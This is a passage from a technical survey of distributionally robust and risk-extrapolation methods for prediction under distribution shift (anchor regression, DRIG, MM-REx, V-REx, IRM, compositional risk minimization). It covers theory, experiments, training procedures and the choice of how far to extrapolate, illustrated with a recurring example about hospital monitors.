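Its minimizer is $b_3 = (1-\gamma')/(2+\gamma')$ for $\gamma'$ up to 1, and zero for larger $\gamma'$. The weight on the second monitor falls from 0.5 without unseen shifts to 0.2 at $\gamma' = 0.5$, and from $\gamma' = 1$ onward the best predictor is the causal predictor, which ignores this monitor. At $\gamma' = 9$, the causal predictor's worst-case risk is 10, against 20.75 for the limiting MM-REx predictor. Both numbers far exceed the risks of 1 and 2.75 in the table because the analyst in this calculation does not know that $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$. Knowing this from the subject matter helps more here than any choice of $\tau$.

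The general theorem gives a lower bound for every method. Let $C_{\text{ker}}$ be the greatest possible length of the unidentified part of $\beta_c$. The worst-case risk is then at least

$$\gamma'\, C_{\text{ker}}^2 + (\text{the lowest worst-case risk over the seen shifts alone}).$$

The best achievable risk levels off as the seen shifts grow stronger, but when there are also unseen shifts, it grows in proportion to $\gamma'$ however much data the analyst has. Above a certain strength, the best predictor puts no weight on the unseen test directions, which Kostin and colleagues call abstaining from prediction there. Its worst-case risk follows the same formula, except that the second term is the lowest risk among predictors that abstain. In the example with $\gamma' = 9$, the total is $9 + 1 = 10$, slightly above the general bound of 9.5.

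Anchor regression and least squares do worse, with worst-case risks that grow with slope $(C_{\text{ker}} + w)^2$, where $w$ is the length of their coefficient vector along the unseen test directions. The same formula gives a slope of 2.25 for the limiting MM-REx predictor in the example, compared with 1 for abstaining. Kostin and colleagues show that anchor regression is optimal as the unseen shifts shrink to zero, and report analogous results for DRIG.

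Simulations with normally distributed data agree with the theory. When shifts occurred only in directions seen in training, the worst-case risk of anchor regression stayed nearly constant as the shifts grew, while that of least squares rose. When unseen directions were added, the risks of both methods rose steeply, while the risk of the estimator built on the new criterion stayed close to the lower bound.

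They also tested the methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each of 28 genes served as the target, with the three genes most correlated with it as inputs. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which an experiment had disabled one of the three inputs. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that disabled a different input. At 0%, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once the test data included unseen interventions, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new estimator then did best, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen interventions. These problems have only three inputs each, but they show, as the two monitors did, that training for robustness to the wrong shift can be worse than not training for robustness at all.

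### Combining attributes that never occurred together

Added assumptions can extend coverage to some unseen environments. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) study data where each environment is a combination of labelled attributes and some combinations are missing from training. In the Waterbirds dataset, the attributes are bird type and background, and the missing combination might be waterbirds on land.

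Their assumption is that each attribute contributes its own term to the log-density of the image $x$:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{bird}, \text{background}) = -E_1(x, \text{bird}) - E_2(x, \text{background}) - \text{constant}.$$

The functions $E_1$ and $E_2$ are called energies, and the constant, which depends on the group but not on the image, makes the density integrate to one. The energies of the missing group, waterbirds on land, follow from those of the three observed groups. They equal the energies of landbirds on land, minus those of landbirds on water, plus those of waterbirds on water, because the landbird and water terms cancel.

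The weights are 1, −1 and 1, so this is an affine combination of log-densities instead of densities. Mahajan and colleagues give an example with four normal distributions in the plane, centred at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, where the group at $(-1,-1)$ is missing. Combining the other three log-densities with weights 1, 1 and −1 recovers the missing distribution exactly. Applying the same weights to the densities, as MM-REx does implicitly, gives a signed measure with the right mean but negative density around $(1,1)$.

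The method, compositional risk minimization (CRM), avoids estimating image densities. It trains a classifier to predict the whole group, bird and background together, by adding one learned term per attribute. It then replaces the groups' training frequencies with equal ones and computes each group's constant, including the missing group's, as an average over the training images. Skipping this last calculation lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.7% to 55.7%.

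Mahajan and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is optimal for every group in the discrete affine hull, the set of attribute combinations that are affine combinations of observed ones when each attribute value is coded as a separate 0-or-1 variable. For two attributes, the hull can be found on a grid with bird types as rows and backgrounds as columns. Observed cells that share a row or column are connected, and each connected cluster extends to every cell where one of its rows meets one of its columns. If each attribute has $d$ values, $2d-1$ well-chosen observed groups are enough for the hull to contain all $d^2$ groups.

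They also prove that no method can go beyond the hull under this assumption alone. Suppose the training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. These two cells share no row or column, so the hull contains no other combinations. Adding any function of the image to the waterbird energy and subtracting it from the water energy leaves the density of waterbirds on water unchanged, but changes the predicted density of waterbirds on land. All these versions fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which is correct, just as they didn't determine the coefficient of the second monitor.

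Coverage grows quickly when attributes vary more freely. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and the theorem implies that about 1,700 randomly chosen ones are enough to cover all of them with probability at least 90%.

Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from training and tested on all groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the removed groups. For logit adjustment, which corrects a classifier's outputs for how often each group occurs in training, the table shows the better of two methods. Some of the 360 groups in NICO++ were already missing from its training data.

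| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit adjustment | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 40.3% |

With all four Waterbirds groups in training, group DRO reached 87.3% and CRM 86.0%, so removing a group lowered group DRO's score by 45 points and CRM's by 7. CRM's lead over logit adjustment is within the noise on Waterbirds but large on CelebA. CRM helps only if someone has labelled the attributes and each attribute value in the missing combination occurs somewhere in the training data. It would not help with a monitor unlike any in the training hospitals.

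### Building environments from a single distribution

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* instead constructs the missing variation from data that contain none. It assumes that $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal predictor and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the prediction $g_0(X)$. The noise may still depend on other parts of $X$, so the inputs can include effects of $Y$.

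Under this assumption, the causal predictor's mean squared error is the same for patients with low, middling or high predicted values. One can therefore create artificial environments by reweighting patients according to a candidate predictor's own output, for instance by keeping only those whose predicted pressure is below a threshold. The causal predictor has the same risk in all these environments, while the risk of many other predictors varies. The method compares the risk below each threshold with the overall risk, weights the difference by the share of patients below the threshold, squares it, and averages over thresholds. It then multiplies this average by a penalty strength $\lambda$ and adds the result to the training risk.

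As $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches the causal predictor if it is also true that every predictor with constant error along its own predictions is uncorrelated with $\varepsilon$. Data from a single distribution are not enough to test this condition. It fails when all variables are jointly normal and least squares differs from the causal predictor. The least-squares residual is then independent of the inputs, so least squares has no penalty and a lower risk than the causal predictor, and the method returns it for every $\lambda$.

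The version for several environments, which computes the penalty separately in each, still fails on the extended running example if the noise is normal. The limiting MM-REx predictor $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_3$ is the least-squares predictor from $X_1$ and $X_3$ in both environments. Its penalty is zero in both, and its risk is half that of the causal predictor.

The method can succeed on a single distribution when the noise is far from normal. In one simulation, the noise in both the target and its effect had two peaks. ERM's mean squared error was 2.86 on data like the training data, and between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to the mechanism that generates the effect. The new method's error was about 4.01 throughout, the same as the causal predictor's.

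At a finite $\lambda$, the worst-case guarantee covers only changes in how common each predicted value is, with the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ held fixed. A noisier monitor changes that distribution, so protection against it depends on recovering the causal predictor. The paper therefore also combines its penalty with DRIG, which covers changes to the mechanisms, but only in directions that appear in the training environments.

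A test on gene data compares the two sources of protection. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. The test set consisted of the 50 experiments on which least squares did worst among those that suppressed genes outside this group of ten. The table gives the worst error over these 50 experiments as the number of intervention environments in training increases.

| Intervention environments in training | Pooled least squares | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
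|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Synthetic environments built from untreated cells alone did better than DRIG with three real interventions. DRIG did better once it had five, and further real interventions barely changed the synthetic method's error. These are best-case figures, because each method used the settings that gave the lowest error on the test experiments, which an analyst without access to those experiments could not identify.

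### Inputs outside the observed range

The linear guarantees cover arbitrarily large shifts because a straight line's values on an interval determine its values everywhere. A flexible model lacks this property. If no training hospital gives a dose above 10 mg, every weighted combination of the training distributions, with or without negative weights, assigns zero probability to higher doses. The model's predictions at 12 mg therefore do not affect the objectives of group DRO, MM-REx or V-REx.

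Christiansen and colleagues prove an impossibility result for the case where the causal function can be any continuous function and interventions can move the inputs into a region that the training data do not contain. For every predictor and every number $c$, some causal model matches the training distribution exactly, yet the predictor's worst-case risk under that model exceeds the best possible by at least $c$. This holds even if the data determine the causal function perfectly within the observed range.

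A limit on how fast the function can change gives a weaker but useful guarantee. Suppose its slope never exceeds $K$ and the new inputs lie at most a distance $\delta$ from the observed range. Two such functions that agree at the edge of the range can differ by at most $2K\delta$ at these inputs. If every intervention also breaks the link between the inputs and any hidden variables, a predictor that matches the causal function within the range has a worst-case risk at most $4K^2\delta^2$ above the best possible. With $K = 1$, this bound on the excess risk is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 and 4 at a distance of 1. The causal predictor's risk in the running example is 1, so the guarantee is useful only near the observed range.

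Exact guarantees at any distance require a class of functions whose values within the observed range determine their values elsewhere. Polynomials of a fixed degree have this property, and so do smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the range. Christiansen and colleagues' estimator, NILE, assumes the second class. It fits a flexible curve within the range, using an observed variable that shifts the input, and extends the curve linearly. This linear extension cannot be checked against the data. Widening the range itself is safer where possible, and Christiansen and colleagues regard the common practice of training on rotated or recoloured copies of images as a way to do so.

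The problem remains even when the relation between inputs and target is linear, if the environment affects the inputs in an unknown way. Christiansen and colleagues consider an anchor that takes values never seen in training and affects the inputs through an arbitrary continuous function. If a hidden variable also affects both inputs and target, every predictor except the causal one can have arbitrarily large excess risk. They note that a similar result holds when the anchor is a category, such as a hospital label, and the test data come from a category absent from training.

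## Training a model against each set

Group DRO, MM-REx and V-REx all build their objectives from the $m$ training risks, so any standard optimizer can in principle minimize them. Negative weights make this harder because they subtract curvature and amplify sampling noise. A large network that memorizes its training data can also make all three objectives small without becoming robust.

### Subtracting a convex risk

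A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum. If every training risk is convex in the model's parameters, then so are every mixture of them and their maximum, which group DRO minimizes. An affine combination can give a risk a negative weight, which turns its upward curvature downward, so an affine combination of convex risks may not be convex.

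In the running example, the second derivatives of $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 4 and 6. The combination $(1+\tau)R_2 - \tau R_1$ has second derivative $6+2\tau$, which is always positive. The reverse combination, $(1+\tau)R_1 - \tau R_2$, has second derivative $4-2\tau$, which is negative once $\tau$ exceeds 2. MM-REx still has a convex objective here because environment 2 has the larger risk at every nonzero $b$, so the first combination is always the maximum.

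Other environments do cause trouble. Suppose environment 1 has $t=2$ and $s=1$, and environment 2 has $t=1$ and $s=3$. Then $R_2-R_1 = b^2+2b-1$, and the MM-REx objective at $\tau=8$ is

$$3.5\,b^2 - 3b + 1.5 + 8.5\,\big|b^2+2b-1\big| .$$

It has local minima at $b=0.414$, where both risks are 0.86, and at $b=-2.414$, where both are 29.1. Gradient descent from any start below $b=-2$ ends at the second minimum. Few analysts would start there in a model with one parameter, but in a network they can't tell from the parameters which starting points are bad.

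*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* leaves open when affine combinations of risks are convex. For linear models with squared loss, an ordering of the environments is enough for convexity. Shen and colleagues prove that if the data have a reference environment, the DRIG objective $R_0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e(R_e-R_0)$ is strictly convex for $\gamma \ge 1$. Each difference $R_e-R_0$ is then a convex quadratic. The proof requires only the second-moment matrices of $(X,Y)$ to be ordered and uses no causal model. By the same reasoning, MM-REx is convex for every $\tau$ if one environment dominates the others.

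### A repeated game against an adversary

Rosenfeld and colleagues, in their paper on online learning, compare the difficulty of interpolation and extrapolation in a game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner picks parameters $\beta_t$, and an adversary then picks weights on the environments. The learner's loss is the weighted risk $f_t(\beta_t)$. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight:

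$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta_t) - \min_\beta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor or falls below it. All the environments' risks are strongly convex, meaning their curvature never falls below some positive number.

When the adversary can choose only mixtures, the best achievable regret grows like $\log T$. ERM achieves this rate by refitting to all the environments met so far. The lower bound depends on how large a gradient the adversary can force at every parameter value. In the running example, the two risks have gradients $4b-2$ and $6b-2$, and at least one of them has size 0.4 or more at every $b$. With curvatures of 4 and 6, the lower bound is only about $0.0011\log T$.

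Extrapolation changes the result completely. Take the two strongly convex functions

$$f_1(\beta) = \beta^2, \qquad f_2(\beta) = \beta^4 + \frac{\beta^2}{2\tau}.$$

At $\tau=1$, the combination $2f_1-f_2$ is $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$, which falls without limit as $\beta$ grows. The adversary plays this combination whenever the learner picks $|\beta_t|<1$ and plays $f_1$ otherwise. The learner's loss is therefore never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the adversary plays $f_1$. If the adversary plays $f_1$ in at least half the rounds, the regret is at least $T/2$, because the fixed choice $\beta=0$ would have had zero loss. Otherwise, the fixed choice $\beta=2$ would have had a loss of −10 in more than half the rounds and 4 in the rest, for a total below $-3T$, so the regret is more than $3T$. In both cases regret grows in proportion to $T$, and a similar argument works for every $\tau>0$.

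The adversary wins by exploiting a signed measure, since no real environment has a negative mean squared error. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker adversary, which must fix all its moves before the game starts. Two results hold for this adversary:

- Regret is at least of order $\sqrt T$. The proof chooses two strongly convex risks whose weighted difference is an arbitrary convex loss with no guaranteed curvature. Known lower bounds for such losses then apply. For $T=10{,}000$, $\sqrt T$ is 100 and $\log T$ is about 9, so the learner needs more rounds to reach the same average regret, but not hopelessly many.
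- Achieving regret that grows more slowly than $T$ is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. The proof encodes the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. If $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix, the size of this set is 1 divided by the minimum of $\beta^\top(I+A)\beta$ over nonnegative $\beta$ that sum to one. This function is generally not convex, but it is an affine combination of two functions that are.

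A version of ERM that adds random noise to its objective can match the $\sqrt T$ rate, but it needs a subroutine that approximately minimizes non-convex functions. So extrapolation can be computationally hard while requiring only moderately more rounds.

These theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every collection of convex risks, but they do not show that a particular MM-REx problem is hard. MM-REx minimizes the maximum weighted sum of the training risks over all allowed weights. These include equal weights, so its objective is never below the average training risk. For the two functions above at $\tau=1$, this maximum rises as $\beta$ moves away from zero in either direction, and gradient descent finds the minimum easily.

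The theorem concerns how regret grows over a long sequence of rounds in which the learner keeps retraining, so ERM's optimality there does not mean that it minimizes the worst-case risk in the next environment. In the running example, ERM's worst training risk is 0.68, while group DRO's is 0.667. Rosenfeld and colleagues present the game as a supplement to the single-round problem, which remains relevant when a single mistake would be very harmful.

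### Sampling noise

An analyst can only estimate the risks, and large weights magnify the estimation errors. If the estimates are independent and have the same standard error, the standard error of their weighted sum is that value multiplied by $\sqrt{\sum_e\lambda_e^2}$. With two such estimates and $\tau=8$, the weights 9 and −8 give a factor of $\sqrt{145}\approx 12$, compared with 0.71 for the plain average.

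Suppose all the noise in the running example is normal and each environment has 1,000 patients. At $b=1/11$, each estimated risk has a standard error of about 0.038. The extrapolated risk is 0.91, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.45. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would require about 82,000 patients per environment.

Extrapolation adds less noise to the fitted predictor than to the estimated risk, because it also makes the objective more sharply curved. With 1,000 patients per environment, minimizing $9\hat R_2-8\hat R_1$ gives $b = 0.09$ (standard error 0.057), while ERM gives $b = 0.40$ (standard error 0.011). The extrapolated estimate is about five times as noisy as ERM's, but still clearly different from it.

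Noise also affects which environment appears worst. At $b=1/11$, the true risks differ by only 0.008. In fresh samples of 1,000 patients from each environment, environment 1 has the larger estimated risk about 44% of the time. If training uses batches of this size, the weights jump between $(-8, 9)$ and $(9,-8)$ from step to step.

V-REx avoids the jumps, but its penalty is biased. The expected squared difference between two estimated risks is the true squared difference plus the variances of both estimates. At $b=1/11$, these variances sum to about 40 times the true squared difference, so the penalty mostly measures sampling noise. One can remove the bias by splitting each environment's batch in half, computing the risk difference on each half, and multiplying the two differences. The expected product is the true squared difference.

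### The start of training

A penalty can suppress useful features if it acts before the model has learned them. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse the start of training with tools from the physics of phase transitions. Their simplest model has one input $X$ and two layers, so its prediction is $w\theta X$, and $\beta = w\theta$ is the total weight on the input. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment $e$ is

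$$R_e = R_e^0 - c_e\beta + \tfrac12 q_e\beta^2, \qquad c_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XY],\quad q_e=\mathbb{E}_e[X^2],$$

where $R_e^0$ is the risk of predicting zero. The training objective also contains a weight-decay term, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$.

Both $w$ and $\theta$ start near zero, so second-order terms in $(w,\theta)$ determine whether the model begins to use the input, and fourth-order terms determine how much weight the input ends up with. If $R_e^0$ is the same in every environment, the leading term of the V-REx penalty is $\mathrm{Var}(c_e)\,\beta^2$, and that of the penalty in the practical version of IRM is $\beta^2$ times the average of $c_e^2$. Both are fourth-order because $\beta^2=w^2\theta^2$, so neither penalty can stop a shortcut (an input whose relation to the target varies between environments) from starting to grow. Group DRO affects early growth because it changes the average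 of the $c_e$ that drives it.

The two penalties also treat stable inputs differently. V-REx penalizes an input only if its $c_e$ varies, whereas IRM initially penalizes every predictive input. To see how much this matters, take a shortcut with $c_e$ of 0.9 and 0.3 and a stable input with $c_e=0.6$ in both environments, each in a model of its own. Let $q_e=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, and multiply each penalty, averaged over environments, by 100. Solving Wang and colleagues' equations gives these final weights:

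| Objective | Weight on shortcut | Weight on stable input |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Group DRO | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| V-REx | 0.026 | 0.500 |
| IRM, penalty from the start | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| IRM, penalty added after ERM | 0.006 | 0.599 |

The IRM penalty on the stable input's weight $\beta$ is zero at $\beta=0$ and at $\beta=0.6$ but positive in between. If the weight starts near zero, it cannot get past this barrier, and the model ends up making almost constant predictions. If ERM has already brought the weight to 0.5, the same penalty pushes it up toward 0.6.

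V-REx has no such barrier here, as long as predicting zero has the same risk in every environment. Otherwise its penalty has a second-order term, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_e^0,c_e)\,\beta$. If the target varies more in the environments where a shortcut is strongest, this term makes the model learn the shortcut sooner.

Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in small ReLU networks. V-REx gradually reduced the shortcut's influence without removing it, while under group DRO that influence stayed at a plateau. The penalty also suppressed stable inputs at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples make a stable input look variable. The theory assumes weights near zero, so it applies less directly to a network that starts from pretrained features.

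### When to switch the penalty on

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that the timing of the IRM and V-REx penalties was critical on Colored MNIST. The best results came from training for about 100 epochs with a weak penalty, then raising it abruptly while lowering the learning rate in proportion. Raising the penalty gradually did significantly worse, though still better than chance.

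Raising either penalty too early made the network give the same prediction for every input. The one-input model explains this for IRM but not for V-REx. For V-REx, a possible reason is that a network's first features mix shape and colour, so the penalty cannot penalize one without the other. After a few epochs, accuracy was already about 85% in training and 15% at test, close to the 85% and 10% expected from a rule that uses only colour. Accuracy on uncoloured digits kept rising after that, so the network was still learning shape while its predictions followed colour.

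Raising the penalty too late also failed, because the network had already begun to memorize individual images. The paper suggests raising it when the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on held-out images from the same environments begins to widen. In Colored MNIST, no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on the pooled training data, so higher accuracy must come from memorization. The paper describes its evidence for this timing as observational. The suggestion came from the same training runs that support it, so it needs a test on another task.

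Another approach is to give the network useful features before applying any penalty. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, argue that penalties for robustness are often either too strong to optimize reliably or too weak to work. Their method trains in several episodes, each of which prevents the network from relying on features already found. It then trains a single network to represent all these features and uses it as the starting point for training with the penalty.

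### Networks that memorize

A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings every training risk close to zero. If nonnegative risks in two environments sum to $\delta$, their variance is at most $\delta^2/4$, so the V-REx penalty vanishes as the loss does. On Colored MNIST, plain ERM eventually drove both the V-REx and IRM penalties close to zero, although its objective included neither. MM-REx keeps its weights of 9 and −8, but the gradients they multiply also vanish.

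Yoshida and Slavakis prove a corresponding bound for IRM. If the training risks sum to at most $\delta$, the IRM penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the risk's gradient changes as one rescales the model's output. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore keep the penalty small by fitting the training data well, which is easiest when the environments are similar.

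To address this, Yoshida and Slavakis extrapolate the IRM penalty, which in effect adds synthetic distribution shifts. In a linear simulation with ten parameters and two similar environments, this reduced the average squared error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.50 with a variance penalty and to 0.22 with a minimax penalty. The minimax version also did better with a three-layer network on Colored MNIST, but the ranking reversed with ResNet-18, a much larger image network. With ResNet-18, the variance version scored 68.1% on Colored MNIST, the minimax version 66.8% and ordinary IRM 64.7%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the reversal to abrupt changes in which environment has the largest penalty.

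However, extrapolation does not solve the problem of memorization. Under squared loss, an example contributes zero gradient once the network fits it exactly, so the extrapolated penalty is zero when the network fits every example exactly.

For linear classifiers, the choice of penalty is not the only cause of the problem. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study data with a label $y$ of $-1$ or $1$ and normally distributed inputs with mean $y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s$. The core signal $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while the strength $\theta$ of the spurious signal $\mu_s$ varies. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ from $-1$ to $1$.

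They prove that in some settings of this kind, with far more dimensions than examples, the following all hold with high probability. Some classifier separates the training data perfectly and ignores the spurious signal. A method that does not require perfect separation achieves arbitrarily low robust error. But any learning rule that separates the training data with at least a specified margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

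The proof first shows that, in very high dimensions, the data contain almost no information about directions outside the span of the training examples, so any part of the classifier outside that span barely affects its predictions on new data. It then shows that, within the span, classifying every example correctly by some margin requires substantial weight on the examples from the environment with $\theta=1$, which carry the spurious signal. Once the classifier responds to the spurious signal at least as strongly as to the core signal, the spurious signal cancels the core signal at some $\theta$, where the classifier does no better than chance. The perfect separator that ignores the spurious signal exists, but no algorithm can reliably identify it from the data.

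This result extends the earlier ones on reweighting, which covered particular methods, to every rule that separates the data with a margin. It holds only for linear classifiers, and only when the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear classifiers.

Their alternative fits one classifier per environment on half of the examples, giving $w_1$ and $w_2$, and then uses the held-out half to choose only the two weights in $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. The combined classifier must give positive examples the same average score in both environments. With unlimited data, this requires $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$. If $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the weights are proportional to −1 and 2, so the method extrapolates from the first classifier past the second. Two weights are too few to memorize the held-out half, so the constraint remains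 informative.

In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, V-REx, IRM and group DRO all had better robust accuracy than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all three fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. The two-stage method, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, continued to learn robust classifiers.

### Procedures for linear models

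For MM-REx under squared loss, an analyst can often find the exact solution without gradient descent:

1. Estimate the second-moment matrix of $(X,Y)$ in each environment.
2. For each environment $k$, combine the matrices with weight $1+(m-1)\tau$ on $k$ and $-\tau$ on each of the others. If the block for the inputs has only positive eigenvalues, solve the least-squares problem for the combined matrix.
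3. Check whether environment $k$ has the largest risk at that solution. If it does, the solution is the global minimum.
4. If no environment passes, minimize the closed-form objective numerically from several starting points, including the ERM solution.

A solution that passes step 3 is optimal even if the full objective is not convex, because the objective is never smaller than the combination for $k$ and equals it where that combination is smallest. In the running example at $\tau=8$, environment 2 passes with $b=1/11$, and environment 1 fails step 2 because its combination has second derivative −12.

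Group DRO is the case $\tau=0$. DRIG with a known reference environment needs a single least-squares fit, with weight $1-\gamma(1-\omega_0)$ on the reference and $\gamma\omega_e$ on each other environment. The V-REx weights depend on the solution, so it is best to start with a small $\kappa$ and raise it in steps, beginning each fit from the previous solution.

### Procedures for networks

All three objectives can share one training loop:

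1. Set aside part of each training environment. Record the risk of the best constant prediction in each environment for comparison.
2. At each step, draw equally large batches from all environments and compute the $m$ risks.
3. Train with the average risk until the held-out risks stop improving quickly. Group DRO can skip this stage.
4. Switch to the chosen objective. For group DRO, update the environment weights gradually, as in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. For MM-REx, find the worst environment again at every step. For V-REx, add the variance penalty to the sum of the risks. Lower the learning rate in proportion to any large increase in the weights or penalty.
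5. Stop before the training risks approach zero, or compute the penalty on held-out data and let it adjust only a few parameters.

The log should contain each environment's training and held-out risk, the effective weights, and the size of the penalty relative to the average risk. If no effective weight is negative, V-REx is not extrapolating.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk equals that of a constant prediction (0.693 for log loss with two balanced classes) | The penalty began before the network had useful features | Start it later or from a pretrained network |
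| Training risks and penalty are near zero, but held-out risks are unequal | Memorization | Stop earlier, regularize more, or use held-out data for the penalty |
| All risks rise to the level of the hardest environment | That environment may have more noise in $Y$ | Train a model on that environment alone; if its risk is no lower, reconsider the objective |
| Accuracy is below chance in every training environment | The network has learned a reversed shortcut | Restart from the ERM solution with a weaker penalty |
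| The worst environment changes at almost every step | Sampling noise, or risks that are nearly equal | Use larger batches or switch to V-REx |
| The MM-REx objective falls below the average risk | The weights no longer match the current worst environment | Recompute them at every step |

The reversed shortcut is easy to miss on Colored MNIST, where always predicting the opposite of the colour's usual label gives 90% accuracy at test time. When counting successful settings, the risk extrapolation paper therefore excluded runs that were more accurate at test time than in training.

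## Choosing how far to extrapolate

A larger extrapolation amount $\tau$ protects against stronger shifts but raises the risk when shifts are weak. The best value depends on how strong future shifts will be, which the training data do not show. Every method for choosing $\tau$ therefore relies on expert knowledge, an assumption about how environments arise, or data from the deployment environment.

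### The price of robustness

The table gives the risk of four predictors from the running example on monitors of increasing noise variance $s$.

| Predictor | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Better than the causal predictor until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 (group DRO) | 0.556 | 0.667 | 1.556 | 11.56 | s = 5 |
| τ = 8 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.909 | 1.653 | s = 21 |
| τ = 20 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.934 | 1.104 | s = 45 |
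| Causal | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

The last column follows from the risk formula. A predictor with weight $b$ on the monitor beats the causal one when $(1-b)^2 + s\,b^2 < 1$. Expanding the square and dividing by $b$ gives

$$s < \frac{2-b}{b},$$

which is 5 for $b = 1/3$ and 21 for $b = 1/11$.

Guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. Suppose the analyst plans for noise variance $v$, so that $b = 1/(1+v)$, and the new monitor turns out to have variance $s$. The risk then exceeds the lowest achievable risk by

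$$\frac{(s-v)^2}{(1+s)(1+v)^2}.$$

Planning for 10 when $s$ is 2 gives an excess risk of 0.18, while planning for 2 when $s$ is 10 gives 0.65. The excess risk from too much caution never exceeds that of the causal predictor, $1/(1+s)$, but the excess risk from too little caution grows without limit as $s$ rises.

Whether a large $\tau$ is the right choice depends on the analyst's goal. Suppose 90% of future monitors have noise variance $s = 2$ and 10% have $s = 10$. Risk is linear in $s$, so the expected risk depends only on the average noise variance, 2.8, and is minimized by $\tau = 0.8$. An analyst who wants the lowest risk bound that holds for 95% of monitors needs $\tau = 8$, because the bound must cover some monitors with $s = 10$.

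### Translating between parameters

With two environments, every method in this family minimizes a weighted sum of the two risks. Equating the weights on the shifted environment converts one parameter into another. That weight is $1+\tau$ for MM-REx, $\gamma/2$ for DRIG with equal environment weights, $(1+\lambda)/2$ for causal regularization, and $\tfrac12 + \kappa d/4$ for V-REx, where $d$ is the difference between the two risks at the solution. Hence

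$$\gamma = 2(1+\tau), \qquad \lambda = 1+2\tau, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2+4\tau}{d}.$$

In the running example $d = b^2 = 1/(3+\tau)^2$, which gives the following values.

| Largest s covered | τ | DRIG γ | Causal regularization λ | V-REx κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 504 |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 17 | 4,114 |
| 22 | 20 | 42 | 41 | 43,378 |

Someone who has already trained with V-REx can read the formula backwards: $\tau = \kappa d/4 - \tfrac12$ shows how far the model extrapolated.

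The symbol $\gamma$ means different things in different papers. Berarducci and colleagues use it for the quantity called $\lambda$ here. In DRIG, $\gamma$ depends on the environment weights, which Shen and colleagues suggest making equal or proportional to sample size. If the shifted hospital has a share $\omega$ of the total weight, $\tau$ converts to $\gamma = (1+\tau)/\omega$. With a share of 10%, $\gamma = 10$ corresponds to $\tau = 0$, which extrapolates no further than group DRO.

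### Why ordinary validation favours no extrapolation

Analysts usually set a tuning parameter by holding out some of the training data and keeping the value with the lowest held-out error. If the held-out patients come from the training hospitals, this procedure almost inevitably favors no extrapolation. In the running example, both training risks rise with $\tau$, so the average and the largest held-out risk both select $\tau = 0$ from the values $\tau \ge 0$, however many patients the analyst holds out. Such data can reveal overfitting to individual patients, but not the advantage of a cautious predictor on a noisier monitor, because they include no such monitor.

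A held-out environment can be a worse guide than held-out data from the training environments. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ways of selecting models that must handle unseen combinations of attributes. Accuracy on held-out examples of the training combinations usually selected better models than accuracy on one combination kept out of training. One combination is a small sample of possible shifts, and a poorly trained model can do well on it by luck. The models selected using the training combinations were still, on average, 9.26 percentage points less accurate than an oracle's picks.

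### Subject knowledge

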